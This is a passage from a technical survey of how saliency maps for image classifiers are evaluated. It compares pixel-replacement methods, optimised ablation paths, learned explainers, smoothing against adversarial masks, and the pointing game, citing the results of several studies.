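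A later experiment on medical scans shows how much a bad replacement can hide. Poolpol and colleagues trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant) and tested seven saliency methods on 116 scans. They had rescaled the brightness so that most values lay near 0. They replaced removed pixels with "black" (−10) or "white" (+10), both outside the range of the test scans. They also tried the darkest value in each scan, and attention masking. The table gives deletion areas for four of the methods, where lower is better. The random order serves as a control map, which is known to carry no information about the decision.

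| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When removed pixels are replaced with black, the real maps score almost the same as the random order, and HiResCAM is nominally worse. With attention masking, the gap between the random order and the best maps is 0.176. This failure of black is visible only by comparison with the random control, because Grad-CAM's area hardly changes from one removal method to another. A researcher who tested only Grad-CAM with black would have seen a normal-looking area of 0.347.

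Poolpol and colleagues conclude that saliency maps perform much like random ones when a fixed intensity replaces the removed patches. Their results support this for black but not for white, where the 95% confidence intervals of Grad-CAM and the random order don't overlap. Replacing patches with the darkest value in the scan worked nearly as well as attention masking, perhaps because dark areas are common in MRI. They also stress that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. The top of the ranking depends on it only weakly, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places with differences well within the margin of error. The classifier was mediocre, with an accuracy of 57%.

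The same study found another source of unfair comparisons, unrelated to the replacement. Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class, but a method that uses only the transformer's attention produces the same map for every class. To make the comparison fair, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475 and its insertion area fell from 0.637 to 0.528. Its contrastive score fell from 1.301 to 1.053, below the 1.155 of the attention in the network's last layer. (The random order scored 0.993, close to the expected 1.) Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from access to the class. The averaged maps also used the size of the gradients without their sign, which may account for part of the loss.

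Attention masking is the most convincing replacement for removed pixels in a transformer, but it restricts the ablation path. It uses no baseline image, and each patch is either included or masked. A thresholded path therefore still works if the saliency map gives one value per patch, but tied pixels can't be faded gradually.

### The dispute over inpainting

For networks that can't skip patches, a generative model could replace the removed pixels with something realistic. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) tests saliency maps this way using Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Stable Diffusion repaints the most salient 10% to 50% of the image, with the name of the classifier's second-ranked class as the prompt. The map gets credit only if the classifier then predicts that class. A change from "dog"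 to "jigsaw puzzle" doesn't count, so the test filters out the kind of error that Jain and colleagues described.

The credit also depends on a second saliency map, which the same method makes for the repainted image. The credit is higher if the pixels this map marks for the new class lie in the repainted area or counted for that class before the repainting. This is meant to confirm that the repainting caused the change, but it grades a method using the method's own maps.

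Cohen and colleagues scored each test from 0 to 1 by how well it separated real saliency maps from random ones. Inpainting scored 0.49 on ResNet-50, 0.55 on VGG and 0.69 on AlexNet, all convolutional networks. The best of the three older replacements (deleted pixels, blur and average colour) scored 0.43, 0.42 and 0.32 on the same networks. On a vision transformer, inpainting scored 0.57, about the same as blur and average colour.

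The choice of replacement also changed which saliency method scored best. For the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad came first with the older replacements, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, came first with inpainting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad led because its maps are scattered, so following them leaves many small holes that make the image look unnatural. That is plausible, but the inpainting test may be biased the other way. The generator handles isolated pixels badly, so the researchers first reduce every map to patches of 16 pixels, which suits a coarse map like Grad-CAM better than a speckled one.

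Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 participants to choose the map that better matched the image and the predicted class in cases where inpainting and an older test preferred different maps. Across 656 responses, the participants strongly favoured the map that inpainting had ranked first, and they largely agreed with one another. This result supports only plausibility, because the participants could not know which pixels the classifier had used, though Cohen and colleagues present it as evidence for faithfulness as well.

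Picard and colleagues use the example of a husky on snow to argue against inpainting. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map ranks the snow first, but when the experimenter removes it, the generator fills the gap with new snow based on the dog and the remaining snow. The class score stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad result. If a map wrongly ranks the dog first, the generator replaces the dog with more snow, which strengthens the evidence for the husky class. Picard and colleagues also show two very different masks, one random and one structured, from which a generator reconstructed images with the same content. Both masks would receive similar deletion scores even though they removed different pixels.

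This objection applies only partly to Cohen and colleagues, who prompt the generator for the second-ranked class rather than whatever fits best. But if the generator paints a second animal into the snow, the prediction may switch because of the new animal rather than the missing snow. They noticed a similar problem and stopped at 50% because, beyond that, the generator often reached the new class by adding another object. This could also happen at 30%. Their test shows whether changing the marked pixels can turn the image into the runner-up class, and a region can pass even if it didn't support the original prediction.

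Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) noted in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that an image that looks natural to people may still be off-distribution for the network. They keep the crude replacement but give each altered image a weight from 0 to 1, depending on how close the network's internal features are to those of a known class. An image as typical as the original gets 1, and one no more typical than a completely grey image gets 0. They multiply the class score by this weight when computing a saliency map. Doing the same in a path score would be risky, because an off-distribution frame would count as a frame without the class, which would lower the deletion area of any map that produces such frames early.

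Inpainting is easiest to defend when the experimenter knows that the new content lacks the evidence in question. Jaheen's test on mammograms, which filled a lesion from the surrounding tissue, comes close to this. *IBO* (2024) proposes a diffusion model for microscope images of tissue. When the classifier may be relying on the context, as with the snow, inpainting is least defensible, yet detecting such reliance is one of the main reasons for making a saliency map.

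Filling the removed pixels with a generator also poses a formal problem on an ablation path, because the generator produces new content for every mask. A removed pixel may be white in one frame and brown in the next. The path then has no fixed baseline image, and a change in the class score may come from the new filling instead of the newly removed pixels. In the last frame, no original pixels remain to guide the generator.

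### A baseline image for one particular network

A generator relies on the rest of the picture, so Picard and colleagues argue that the replacement should depend on the network rather than the target image, since an image that contains no evidence for one network can contain a lot for another.

Just before its last step, a classifier condenses an image into a list of internal features, from which it calculates the class scores. Picard and colleagues use optimisation to find a replacement image in which all these features are as close to zero as possible, so that the class scores come only from fixed constants in the last layer. To keep the image from becoming meaningless noise, they set the strength of its coarse and fine patterns to the average in the training images and let the search change only the patterns' positions. In their measurements, this image offered a better compromise between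 removal and strangeness than the other replacements. They made such images for nine networks, and the results differed widely from one network to another.

This image fits directly into an ablation path as x1, because it is the same for every mask and every photograph. But the search may stop before it finds the best image, as they acknowledge. The construction also guarantees little about parts of the image. Although the whole image produces almost no features, a patch of it next to half a dog might produce some. Comparing two classifiers also becomes harder when each has its own baseline image.

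Their argument also counts against blur. Ablation paths often use a blurred copy of the target image as the baseline, as Sagemüller and Verdier do in their bee example. Blurring keeps the photograph's colours and rough layout. Blurred snow is still white, so a classifier that relies on a white background would still have that evidence at the end of the path. This is less likely if the blurred image gets a low class score, and a second run with an unrelated baseline image can test it.

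### Fading or blurring between the two images

With a blurred baseline image, there are two ways to half remove a pixel. The fade mixes the colours of the sharp and blurred images, so a mask value of 0.5 gives a half-transparent overlay of the two. A blur pyramid treats the mask value as a strength of blur, so 0.5 gives a moderately blurred pixel. Both produce the same frame if the mask contains only 0s and 1s. The difference matters for tied pixels and for the paths that Sagemüller and Verdier find by optimisation, whose masks contain many intermediate values.

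The fade's obvious weakness is that it creates transparent overlays, which a classifier may assign to a completely different class. Ablation Paths gives the example of a person half blended into a picture of a hallway, who looks more like a ghost to a human viewer. The pyramid avoids such overlays, but Ablation Paths reports better results with the fade. It suggests that the pyramid's problem may lie at the start of the path, where even a slight blur completely erases the finest detail and the classifier may react at once. A fade with a mask value of 0.1 still keeps at least 90% of that detail's contrast.

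The evidence for the fade is thin. "Ablation Paths" reports how often the peak of an optimised map fell on the object that people had marked. On 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, this happened in 48.3% of cases with the fade and 39.5% with the pyramid. On 100 photographs from VOC, another collection, the pyramid was slightly ahead, with 75.2% against 72.2%. The two versions also smoothed the masks slightly differently, and a peak on the object is not a measure of faithfulness. The fade is a sensible default because it is simple and changes the image gently at first, but these results don't rule out the pyramid.

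## Searching for the best path instead of testing a given map

A saliency map gives one order of removal, and so only one of the many ablation paths that meet the three conditions. If that path has a contrastive score of 1.35, another might reach 1.4 or 1.9. The theoretical maximum of 2 is a poor guide to how much better another path could score, because some photographs don't allow a score that high. In the bicycle example, where the classifier needs to see both wheels, no ranking of the four quarters scores above 1.5.

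Sagemüller and Verdier search for the path with the highest score and condense it into a new saliency map. The highest score found could also serve as a benchmark for existing maps. For example, if the best path found scores 1.40, a map that scores 1.35 ranks the pixels almost as well as that path does. This use is an inference from their definitions, and they did not test it.

A large gap may mean that the search found a better ranking, or that it found an adversarial mask, which preserves the class through small artefacts unrelated to the original decision. Without smoothing, the search often reached nearly perfect scores, and Sagemüller and Verdier treat a cluster of very high scores as a sign of such masks. A small gap can also mislead, since the search may have stopped at a path that is only locally best. An optimised path can contain half-transparent masks that a thresholded path lacks,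 so to compare two rankings, the optimised path should first be converted to a ranking and scored like any other map.

### One step of the search

The search starts from the plain fade. For each frame, it calculates how the class score F would respond if the mask value at a pixel r rose slightly:

g(t, r) = ∂F/∂x(r) · (x1(r) − x0(r)), summed over the colour channels.

The derivative is taken at the frame x(t). Removing more of the pixel would raise the class score if g is positive and lower it if g is negative.

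To increase the retaining score, the mask should rise where g is high and fall where g is low. Raising it everywhere would just remove more of the image, so the search subtracts the spatial average ḡ(t) first:

m(t, r) ← m(t, r) + γ · (g(t, r) − ḡ(t)).

The step size γ limits the change at the most affected pixel to 0.7. For the dissipating score, the plus becomes a minus.

The published listing needs care on two points. It prints a minus sign although the stated aim is to maximise the score, so a programmer should check that the retaining score actually goes up. It also subtracts the average from the image gradient before multiplying by x1 − x0, which does not generally keep the removed area constant. This does little harm, because the last of the following repairs restores the area:

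1. Smooth each mask with a Gaussian filter, to discourage adversarial masks.
2. Push the mask values towards 0 or 1 (saturation).
3. Restore monotonicity by flattening every stretch of time in which a pixel's mask value falls. For example, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 becomes 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, which changes no value by more than 0.1.
4. Clamp all values to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Relabel the times so that the removed area grows at constant speed.

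For example, in the linear model with two pixels and a black baseline image, g is −1.2 for pixel 1 and −1.0 for pixel 2 in every frame. Subtracting the average leaves −0.1 and +0.1, which the largest permitted step scales up to −0.7 and +0.7. At t = 0.5, both of the fade's mask values are 0.5, so the step changes them to −0.2 and 1.2, and clamping turns these into 0 and 1. If the first and last masks stay fixed, the relabelled path removes all of pixel 2 and then all of pixel 1. The average output rises from 1.10 to 1.15, the highest value any path can reach in this model. In a deep network, g differs from frame to frame and changes after every step, so one step is not enough and the search is not guaranteed to find the best path.

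### Half-blended frames and saturation

The fade consists almost entirely of the ghostly overlays that a classifier may assign to unrelated classes. If the masks kept their intermediate values, the search would find out how the classifier responds to transparency instead of how it responds to missing content. Saturation therefore moves each mask value a little closer to 0 or 1:

m ← ½ · (tanh(ζ(2m − 1)) / tanh(ζ) + 1).

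The values 0, 0.5 and 1 do not change. With ζ = 0.8, the setting in most of the reported experiments, 0.6 becomes 0.62. Applying the formula to 0.6 ten times, with no other changes, would give about 0.90. Sagemüller and Verdier say the exact formula matters little as long as it pulls values towards 0 and 1.

Gentle saturation is useful because rounding to 0 or 1 after every step would cancel any update too small to carry a value across 0.5. Saturation reduces the number of half-blended pixels but doesn't eliminate them, because the smoothing filter softens the edges of every region again.

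### What the search costs and what access it needs

A search takes about 50 steps of about 20 classifier evaluations each, so one map needs roughly 1,000 evaluations, all with gradients. Estimating the contrastive score of an existing map from 20 frames per curve takes about 40 evaluations and no gradients. For 100 photographs from COCO, Sagemüller and Verdier had to optimise 310 paths, one for each type of object marked in a photograph, or about 310,000 evaluations. They lacked the computing power to run the whole benchmark.

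The paper calls the method "black-box" because it ignores the classifier's internal layers. The method still needs the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, which software normally computes by working backwards through the whole network. Someone who can only send images to a commercial service and receive probabilities can't run the search in this form.

Other searches need only the classifier's outputs. A greedy search divides the image into regions, tries each remaining one at every step, and adds the one that raises the score most. With 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 evaluations. The search can go wrong at the start if regions raise the score only in combination. In the bicycle photograph, neither wheel raises the score alone, so the first choice is arbitrary.

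*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to begin such a search. CoPAIR groups the regions into larger areas and tests pairs of them. TRACE draws random sets of exactly k regions, keeps the best-scoring sets, and then draws new ones that favour the regions common among them. Greedy search then completes the order. In one example with a model that answers questions about pictures, starting from a TRACE set raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889. Greedy search can therefore leave much room for improvement, which is another reason to treat the best path found as a minimum estimate of what is possible.

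### Two paths on either side of the decision

A path that only has to retain the class can do so by any means, including adversarial ones. Sagemüller and Verdier got more reliable results from a boundary-straddling pair, which consists of a retaining path m↑ and a dissipating path m↓ that stay similar to each other. The search maximises

retaining score of m↑ + dissipating score of m↓ − λ · distance between m↑ and m↓,

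where λ is positive. (The paper prints a plus before λ, which would reward the paths for moving apart unless λ were negative.)

At any time t, both frames have lost the same area and look much alike. Ideally, the classifier still detects the class in the retaining frame but not in the dissipating one, so the few features present only in the retaining frame determine the decision. The two frames used for the contrastive score are instead complements, so with hard masks they share no visible part of the photograph.

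In practice, an extra operation called pinching replaces the distance penalty. Let d = m↓ − m↑ at one pixel and one time. If d = 1, the dissipating path has removed the pixel completely and the retaining path has kept it. Pinching adjusts m↓ so that the difference becomes

d · (1 − ζ) + d² · ζ.

With ζ = 0.5, a difference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.055, while 0.9 shrinks only to 0.855 and 1 stays the same. A difference of −0.2, where the dissipating path has kept more than the retaining path, shrinks to −0.08. Over many steps, every difference below 1 disappears unless the gradients keep restoring it. Sagemüller and Verdier think this filters out unstable features. They concede that an adversarial mask could still work for both paths, but it would have to do so while the paths stay close together.

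The result is still a path, or a pair of paths, and not yet a saliency map. For a single path, one option is to average the visible share 1 − m(t) of each pixel over time, which gives a high value to pixels that disappear late. Another is to take the mask at the last moment when the target class still ranks first. To the eyes of Sagemüller and Verdier, this second kind of map was easier to interpret, but it assumes that the path crosses the decision boundary only once. For a pair, the map is the average of d over time. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, which would give the most salient pixels negative values.)

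### Older methods as special cases

Integrated gradients uses the straight-line path of the plain fade, so it corresponds to the first step of the search. Averaging g(t, r) over time gives the credits of integrated gradients with the opposite sign, because g contains x1 − x0 instead of x0 − x1. In the two-pixel model, g is −1.2 and −1.0, and the credits are 1.2 and 1.0. The search keeps the gradients from different times separate, and after the first step it computes new ones along a path that is no longer straight.

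Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbation (2017) looks for a single mask that hides as much of the image as possible without losing the class. A retaining path leads to the same mask if the classifier's output is always 1 or 0. If the class also does not return once it is lost, the retaining score equals the share of the image removed by the time the class is lost, so maximising the score means finding the largest mask at the decision boundary.

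This equivalence may not hold for real classifiers. Suppose a classifier stops recognizing the class when the grass is hidden, but recognizes it again when the sky is hidden too. A search for a single mask can go directly to the larger mask, but a path has to reach it gradually, and any part of the path where the class isn't recognized lowers the path's score.

RISE resembles the boundary-straddling pair in that it evaluates masked images on both sides of the decision boundary. But no choice of path or score turns the search into RISE, because RISE's random masks form no sequence and it does not optimise anything.

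### Saliency as a Schedule

A search for a single mask has to balance the mask's size against the class score, using a weight that someone has to set. In 2024, Singh and Namboodiri's *Saliency as a Schedule* avoided this choice by optimising masks of all sizes at once. The approach closely resembles ablation paths, although the paper does not cite the work on them.

They optimise one saliency map instead of a separate mask for every moment. They smooth the map s, sharpen its transitions, and derive 20 masks from it by shifting a threshold c:

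visible share of a pixel = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − c))).

This is a soft version of the thresholding that turns a saliency map into a path. After every update, the thresholds are recalculated so that the mask sizes are evenly spaced. The masks never need a monotonicity repair, because lowering the threshold can only reveal more of each pixel. The order of the pixels is also the same in every mask. In an ablation path, the order can change, so one pixel can be ahead of another at t = 0.4 and behind it at t = 0.7. This may raise the score, but the path then no longer corresponds to a single ranking.

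In their quantitative experiments, Singh and Namboodiri maximised the insertion scores minus the deletion scores. This is the contrastive score's objective, but computed with the network's raw output instead of a probability. With 20 masks for each curve and 200 steps, one map takes about 8,000 evaluations with gradients, even for images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

The researchers tested the maps on three collections of small images, with two networks for each. Their method had the largest difference between insertion and deletion area in five of the six combinations. For the network VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the difference was 0.615, compared with 0.469 for the best competitor. In the sixth combination, a network on handwritten digits, their method had a difference of 0.463, compared with 0.476 for the best competitor.

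The test differed from the optimisation, which had used soft masks and blur. It used hard masks and filled removed pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours. However, the competition was weak. None of the four other methods optimises a removal score, and Grad-CAM scored slightly below chance with VGG16 on two collections, perhaps because its feature maps are very coarse for such small images.

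### Learn to Rank

Optimising a new map for every image is slow. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) instead train a second network, the explainer, to produce the maps. The explainer's loss is the deletion area minus the insertion area, so minimising it maximises the contrastive score.

Gradient descent cannot optimize a ranking directly, because a slight change in a saliency value changes neither the order nor the score until two regions swap places. Schinagl and colleagues replace the ranking with a table of numbers between 0 and 1, in which the entry in row i and column j is the degree to which region j holds rank i. They calculate these numbers from the saliency values, add random noise, and then rescale the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1. The sum of the first k rows is a soft mask for the k most salient regions.

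These masks form an ablation path in discrete steps, which follows from the definitions although neither paper points it out:

- No entry is negative, so a removed region never comes back.
- Each row sums to 1, so every step removes the area of one region.
- Each column sums to 1, so every region has gone completely by the end.

In Sagemüller and Verdier's continuous counterpart, the rate of removal is never negative, averages 1 over the image at every moment, and adds up to 1 over time at every pixel.

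To keep the explainer from exploiting artefacts in single pixels, Schinagl and colleagues rank the squares of a grid whose size and position change at random during training. They also penalise isolated peaks. Training an explainer for one vision transformer took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. The trained explainer produces a map in a single pass, and a few optimisation steps on the image can refine it.

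The table shows average results on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with black, average-coloured and blurred baseline images. TIS drops subsets of a transformer's tokens and assesses the effects. MDA is a 2025 method that optimises removal scores separately for each image. The contrastive scores are 1 plus the published differences between insertion and deletion area.

| Method | Contrastive score | Seconds per map |
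|---|---|---|
| Learn to Rank, three refinement steps | 1.527 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 1.496 | 1.167 |
| Learn to Rank, single pass | 1.473 | 0.016 |
| MDA | 1.456 | 13.645 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.369 | 0.251 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.212 | 0.014 |

Including training time, the single-pass explainer takes less total time than MDA after about 1,200 maps. However, it never runs the classifier on the image it is explaining, so its map is a prediction of which ranking would score well. The explainer also processes the image with DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network. The neat object outlines that Schinagl and colleagues praise may come partly from that network and not from the classifier.

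### Being judged by the score one has optimised

A high removal score is evidence in favour of a method that never used the score, but if the method maximised it, the result mainly shows that the optimisation worked. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, turn the objection around by asking why, if the score defines a good explanation, anyone should use a method that doesn't maximise it. They searched for high-scoring explanations of a language model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Their search built up a ranking of the words one at a time and kept the 100 best partial rankings at each stage. On the scale of the contrastive score, it reached 1.720, compared with 1.649 for LIME, the best existing method, and 1.006 for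 random rankings. The search result also served as a benchmark for existing methods, with LIME achieving about nine tenths of the search's advantage over random rankings.

They then looked for signs of overfitting. The search still did best on a measure it had not optimised. Removing 25.2% of the words in its order was enough to change the prediction, compared with 28.1% for LIME. They also trained models on reviews with random labels, in which they had planted words or sentences that gave the label away, so the right explanation was known. The search and LIME both found every planted word. When whole sentences were planted for both labels, an average of 67% of the search's top-ranked words were correct, compared with 72% for LIME. So the search's clear lead on removal scores did not hold consistently when the right explanation was known.

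Images leave far more room to inflate the score artificially. The reviews averaged 19 words, each either present or absent, while a mask for a photograph can contain tens of thousands of values and form patterns of its own. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), optimising the insertion score without constraints gave the largest insertion areas in the study. But on convolutional networks, the optimisation still produced the requested class for 92.8% to 100% of the targets when it started from an entirely black image, so the evidence for the class must have come from the perturbation itself. The method's deletion areas were worse than those of almost every competitor, so an optimised retaining score should at least be checked against the deletion curve.

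The results for *Learn to Rank* suggest that whether an optimiser leads can depend on the test conditions. In a test designed for MDA, with 5,000 photographs that the classifier recognised confidently, the difference between insertion and deletion area was 0.624 for MDA and 0.565 for TIS. TIS was ahead in the larger test with three baseline images. MDA may have adapted to the baseline images of its own test, but the two tests also used different photographs.

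Schinagl and colleagues also applied an explainer trained for one vision transformer to another. It scored 0.650 on the second transformer, compared with 0.715 for an explainer trained for that model. The matching figures for MDA suggest this was the same test in which TIS scored 0.565. If so, an explainer trained for a different network scored higher than TIS did using the tested network itself. Schinagl and colleagues attribute the transfer to accurate networks using similar evidence. That may be true, but it also means that a high score does not show that a map is specific to the network being tested.

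Their most informative check used a planted shortcut. They retrained the classifier on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and it learned to recognise the class perfectly when the circle was present. In a single pass, the explainer, which had been trained on the original classifier, missed the circle and highlighted ordinary features of the photographs. With up to five refinement steps on the retrained classifier, the maps shifted to the circle. This is only a demonstration on a few images, but the correct answer was known in advance and did not come from the score.

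## Setting the smoothing, and how optimised paths did in tests

The search for the best path can raise the score by finding adversarial masks instead of the evidence for the class. Smoothing the masks makes adversarial ones harder to find, but too much smoothing also produces misleading maps.

### How a search finds adversarial masks

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show a photograph that a classifier confidently recognises as a tabby cat. After they apply an optimised mask, the classifier no longer recognises the cat, although the picture looks almost the same to a person. The mask makes tiny changes that together destroy the prediction, without hiding the animal.

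A rough calculation shows how this is possible. A mask for an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 values. Suppose the class score changes by only 0.0002 per unit of mask value at each pixel, upwards at some pixels and downwards at others. If the search shifts every value by 0.05 in the helpful direction, the score changes by about

50,176 × 0.0002 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5.

A person would hardly notice a shift of 0.05 in the blend, but it moves the score by half its range. A gradient search easily finds such patterns because the gradient gives the helpful direction for every pixel.

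Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found more visible artefacts. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another left a pole intact but added sharp marks to the sky beside it. Both stopped the classifier from recognising the image correctly, and a saliency map made from the second would have highlighted the sky. Constant colours and noise caused these artefacts more easily than blur, because they allow sharper contrasts.

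*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) points out that artefacts aren't obviously bad, since they might be relevant to the network's decisions. They do reveal something real about the classifier, but a saliency map is supposed to explain the decision on the target image, which contains no swirls or marks in the sky. Another reason to suppress artefacts is that smoothing improved the paper's measure of soundness, which roughly measures whether a method can also find convincing masks for wrong classes.

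### Why monotonicity does not prevent them

The three conditions on an ablation path restrict how each pixel's mask value develops over time. They don't restrict how much neighbouring pixels differ. This is easy to check with a path built for the purpose:

m(t, r) = t + t(1 − t) · p(r),

where p is any pattern with values between −1 and 1 and an average of 0. For a fine checkerboard of −1 and 1, half the pixels follow t² and the other half follow 2t − t². Both curves rise from 0 to 1 without ever falling, and their average is t, so the path meets all three conditions. At t = 0.5, the mask alternates between 0.25 and 0.75 from one pixel to the next. An adversarial pattern could take the place of the checkerboard.

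Each frame on this path is the plain fade's frame plus t(1 − t) · p · (x1 − x0), so the pattern appears only where the target and baseline images differ. A blurred baseline differs little from the target in smooth areas, so the pattern is faint there, which fits Dabkowski and Gal's advice to blur removed areas instead of blacking them out. The pattern can still appear around edges and textures, where blurring does change the image.

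Pushing the mask values towards 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem either. A path of hard masks can remove every white square of the checkerboard by t = 0.5 and every black square afterwards. Monotonicity stops the search from using an unrelated pattern in every frame, but one pattern that works for much of the path is enough to cause the problem.

### What smoothing removes and what it spoils

A Gaussian filter replaces each mask value with a weighted average of the values at and around that pixel. In the calculation above, suppose that the helpful directions are random and independent from pixel to pixel. After smoothing, the contributions from a pixel's neighbours cancel on average, leaving only the pixel's own contribution, multiplied by its weight in the filter. For a filter with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, that weight is 1/(2π · 5²), or 0.6%, so the expected gain falls from 0.5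 to about 0.003. If the helpful direction is the same across a dog's whole head, smoothing barely changes the mask values inside the head, and most of the gain remains.

Sagemüller and Verdier smooth the masks after every step. Fong and Vedaldi instead optimised a mask of only 28 × 28 values and enlarged it. They also penalised differences between neighbouring values and shifted the mask randomly by a few pixels during the search, so that it could not depend on exact positions. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) builds smoothness into the masks by giving each pixel the largest nearby value, after reducing each value according to its distance from the pixel. An isolated 1 among zeros stays 1 and becomes the centre of a soft disc, whereas ordinary Gaussian smoothing with a standard deviation of 5 pixels would reduce it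 to 0.006. The mask can therefore be smooth and still almost binary.

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) still relies on regularisation, and proposes a new form that permits more detailed masks.

Smoothing a mask usually removes detail. Dabkowski and Gal complain that masks optimised for one image need such a large smoothness penalty that they become blurry and imprecise. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their smoothed masks failed on very small objects.

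Sagemüller and Verdier also show a photograph of a dog where heavy smoothing moved the saliency away from the dog into a corner of the image. This is probably because the filter behaves differently at the border, though that explanation is not from their paper. If the filter averages only over pixels inside the image, a corner pixel has about a quarter of the usual neighbours and keeps about four times as much of its own value as a pixel in the middle. Strong smoothing makes small features almost impossible in the middle, but the search can still form them in the corners. Fong and colleagues avoid such border effects by computing a mask larger than the image and cutting off the margin.

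### Choosing the filter size from the scores

Sagemüller and Verdier propose a tuning rule that needs no annotated images. The experimenter optimises paths for a set of photographs at several filter sizes and plots a histogram of the path scores for each size. A cluster of very high scores is the sign of adversarial masks, so the experimenter increases the filter size until that cluster disappears, and stops there to avoid the opposite error.

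On 100 COCO photographs, the cluster disappeared at a filter size of about 5 pixels, and the share of maps whose peak fell on the right object was highest at 7 pixels. The rule therefore led to roughly the right setting without using the annotations, though on only one small sample. Smoothing can also move a map's peak from the edge of a region to its interior, and so onto the object, without making the map more faithful, which weakens the evidence from this agreement. A filter size in pixels also doesn't carry over to images of another resolution.

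Contrastive paths were an exception, because smoothing alone did not make them reliable. Sagemüller and Verdier fixed the problem by applying a window at the border of the image, which is a weighting that fades out towards the edges. Anyone who optimises the contrastive score should therefore check where the maps peak, since a cluster of peaks along the border might not show in the histogram.

The histogram also says little about a single photograph. If one small feature really is enough for the class, the best retaining path has a score near 1 without any trick. Dabkowski and Gal suggest a check for such cases, which is to crop the image instead of masking it. They cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, enlarge it to the classifier's input size and compute

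log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p),

where a is the rectangle's share of the image and p is the probability of the class in the crop. Lower values are better. A crop of 20% with a probability of 0.8 gives −1.39, and the same crop with a probability of 0.1 gives 0.69. The crop contains no mask pattern, so an adversarial mask loses its effect. However, a salient region that consists of two distant parts needs a large rectangle, and stretching the crop distorts its proportions.

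Another option is to change the replacement. Fong and Vedaldi blurred their finished masks, turned them into hard masks and applied them to 5,000 photographs, using blur, noise and a constant colour as replacements. The class scores fell quickly with all three, although the search for masks normally used only blur. A mask that depended on a fine pattern in one kind of replacement would probably have failed this test.

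### The pointing game

Most of the published evidence on optimised paths comes from the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. For each class of object in a photograph, the experimenter makes a saliency map and finds its highest point. The point is a hit if it lies on an object of that class, and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for a class is the share of its points that are hits, and the final result is the average over all classes. Zhang and colleagues also accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the marked area, to avoid disadvantaging very coarse maps.

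Some of the hits are easy to get without a classifier. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so always pointing at the centre of the image was correct in 69.5% of cases on VOC and 27.7% on COCO. On photographs where the object covers less than a quarter of the image and another type of object is present, the figures fell to 42.6% and 19.4%. On the ImageNet photographs used in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), even a random point had a 61% chance of landing in the box around the object.

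The pointing game also scores only the saliency map's peak. In *READ* (2026), a study of video classifiers, one method had the best pointing score, while another had the largest share of its saliency inside the marked boxes. Neither result shows which method better describes the classifier.

A more serious limit is that the game compares the map with a person's annotation and never checks what the classifier used. In VOC, for example, about a fifth of the horse photographs have a watermark in the lower left corner, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) examined an older type of classifier that relied on this watermark. Editing the watermark out of a horse photograph stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and adding it to a picture of a sports car made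 the classifier predict "horse". The game would count a faithful map for this classifier as a miss because it highlights the corner, and would give a hit to an unfaithful map that highlights the horse.

Zhang and colleagues describe two similar failures, in which their maps highlighted something that often appears with the object instead of the object itself. The map for a sink highlighted a tap, and the map for skis highlighted ski poles. They call this false attention, but the sink map is right if the network really recognises sinks by their taps.

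*Believe The HiPe* (2021) calls the pointing game a somewhat flawed metric but a reasonable proxy if the model is well trained. That seems fair for large differences in score. A method that does no better than pointing at the centre probably has a fault, since most good classifiers use the object at least partly. If two methods both do much better than that, a difference of a few points between them is weak evidence of which is more faithful.

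### Results for optimised paths

Sagemüller and Verdier's 2023 results are for ResNet50, with 1,000 photographs from each collection. The table also gives 2019 results from Fong and colleagues for the same type of network on the full collections. Their own method, extremal perturbations, finds the best smooth mask separately for each of several areas.

| Method | VOC, 1,000 images | COCO, 1,000 images | VOC, full set | COCO, full set |
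|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 70.9% | 26.0% | 69.6% | 27.8% |
| Plain gradient | – | – | 72.3% | 35.0% |
| Optimised ablation paths | 84.3% | 49.3% | – | – |
| RISE | – | – | 86.4% | 54.7% |
| Extremal perturbations | – | – | 88.9% | 56.5% |
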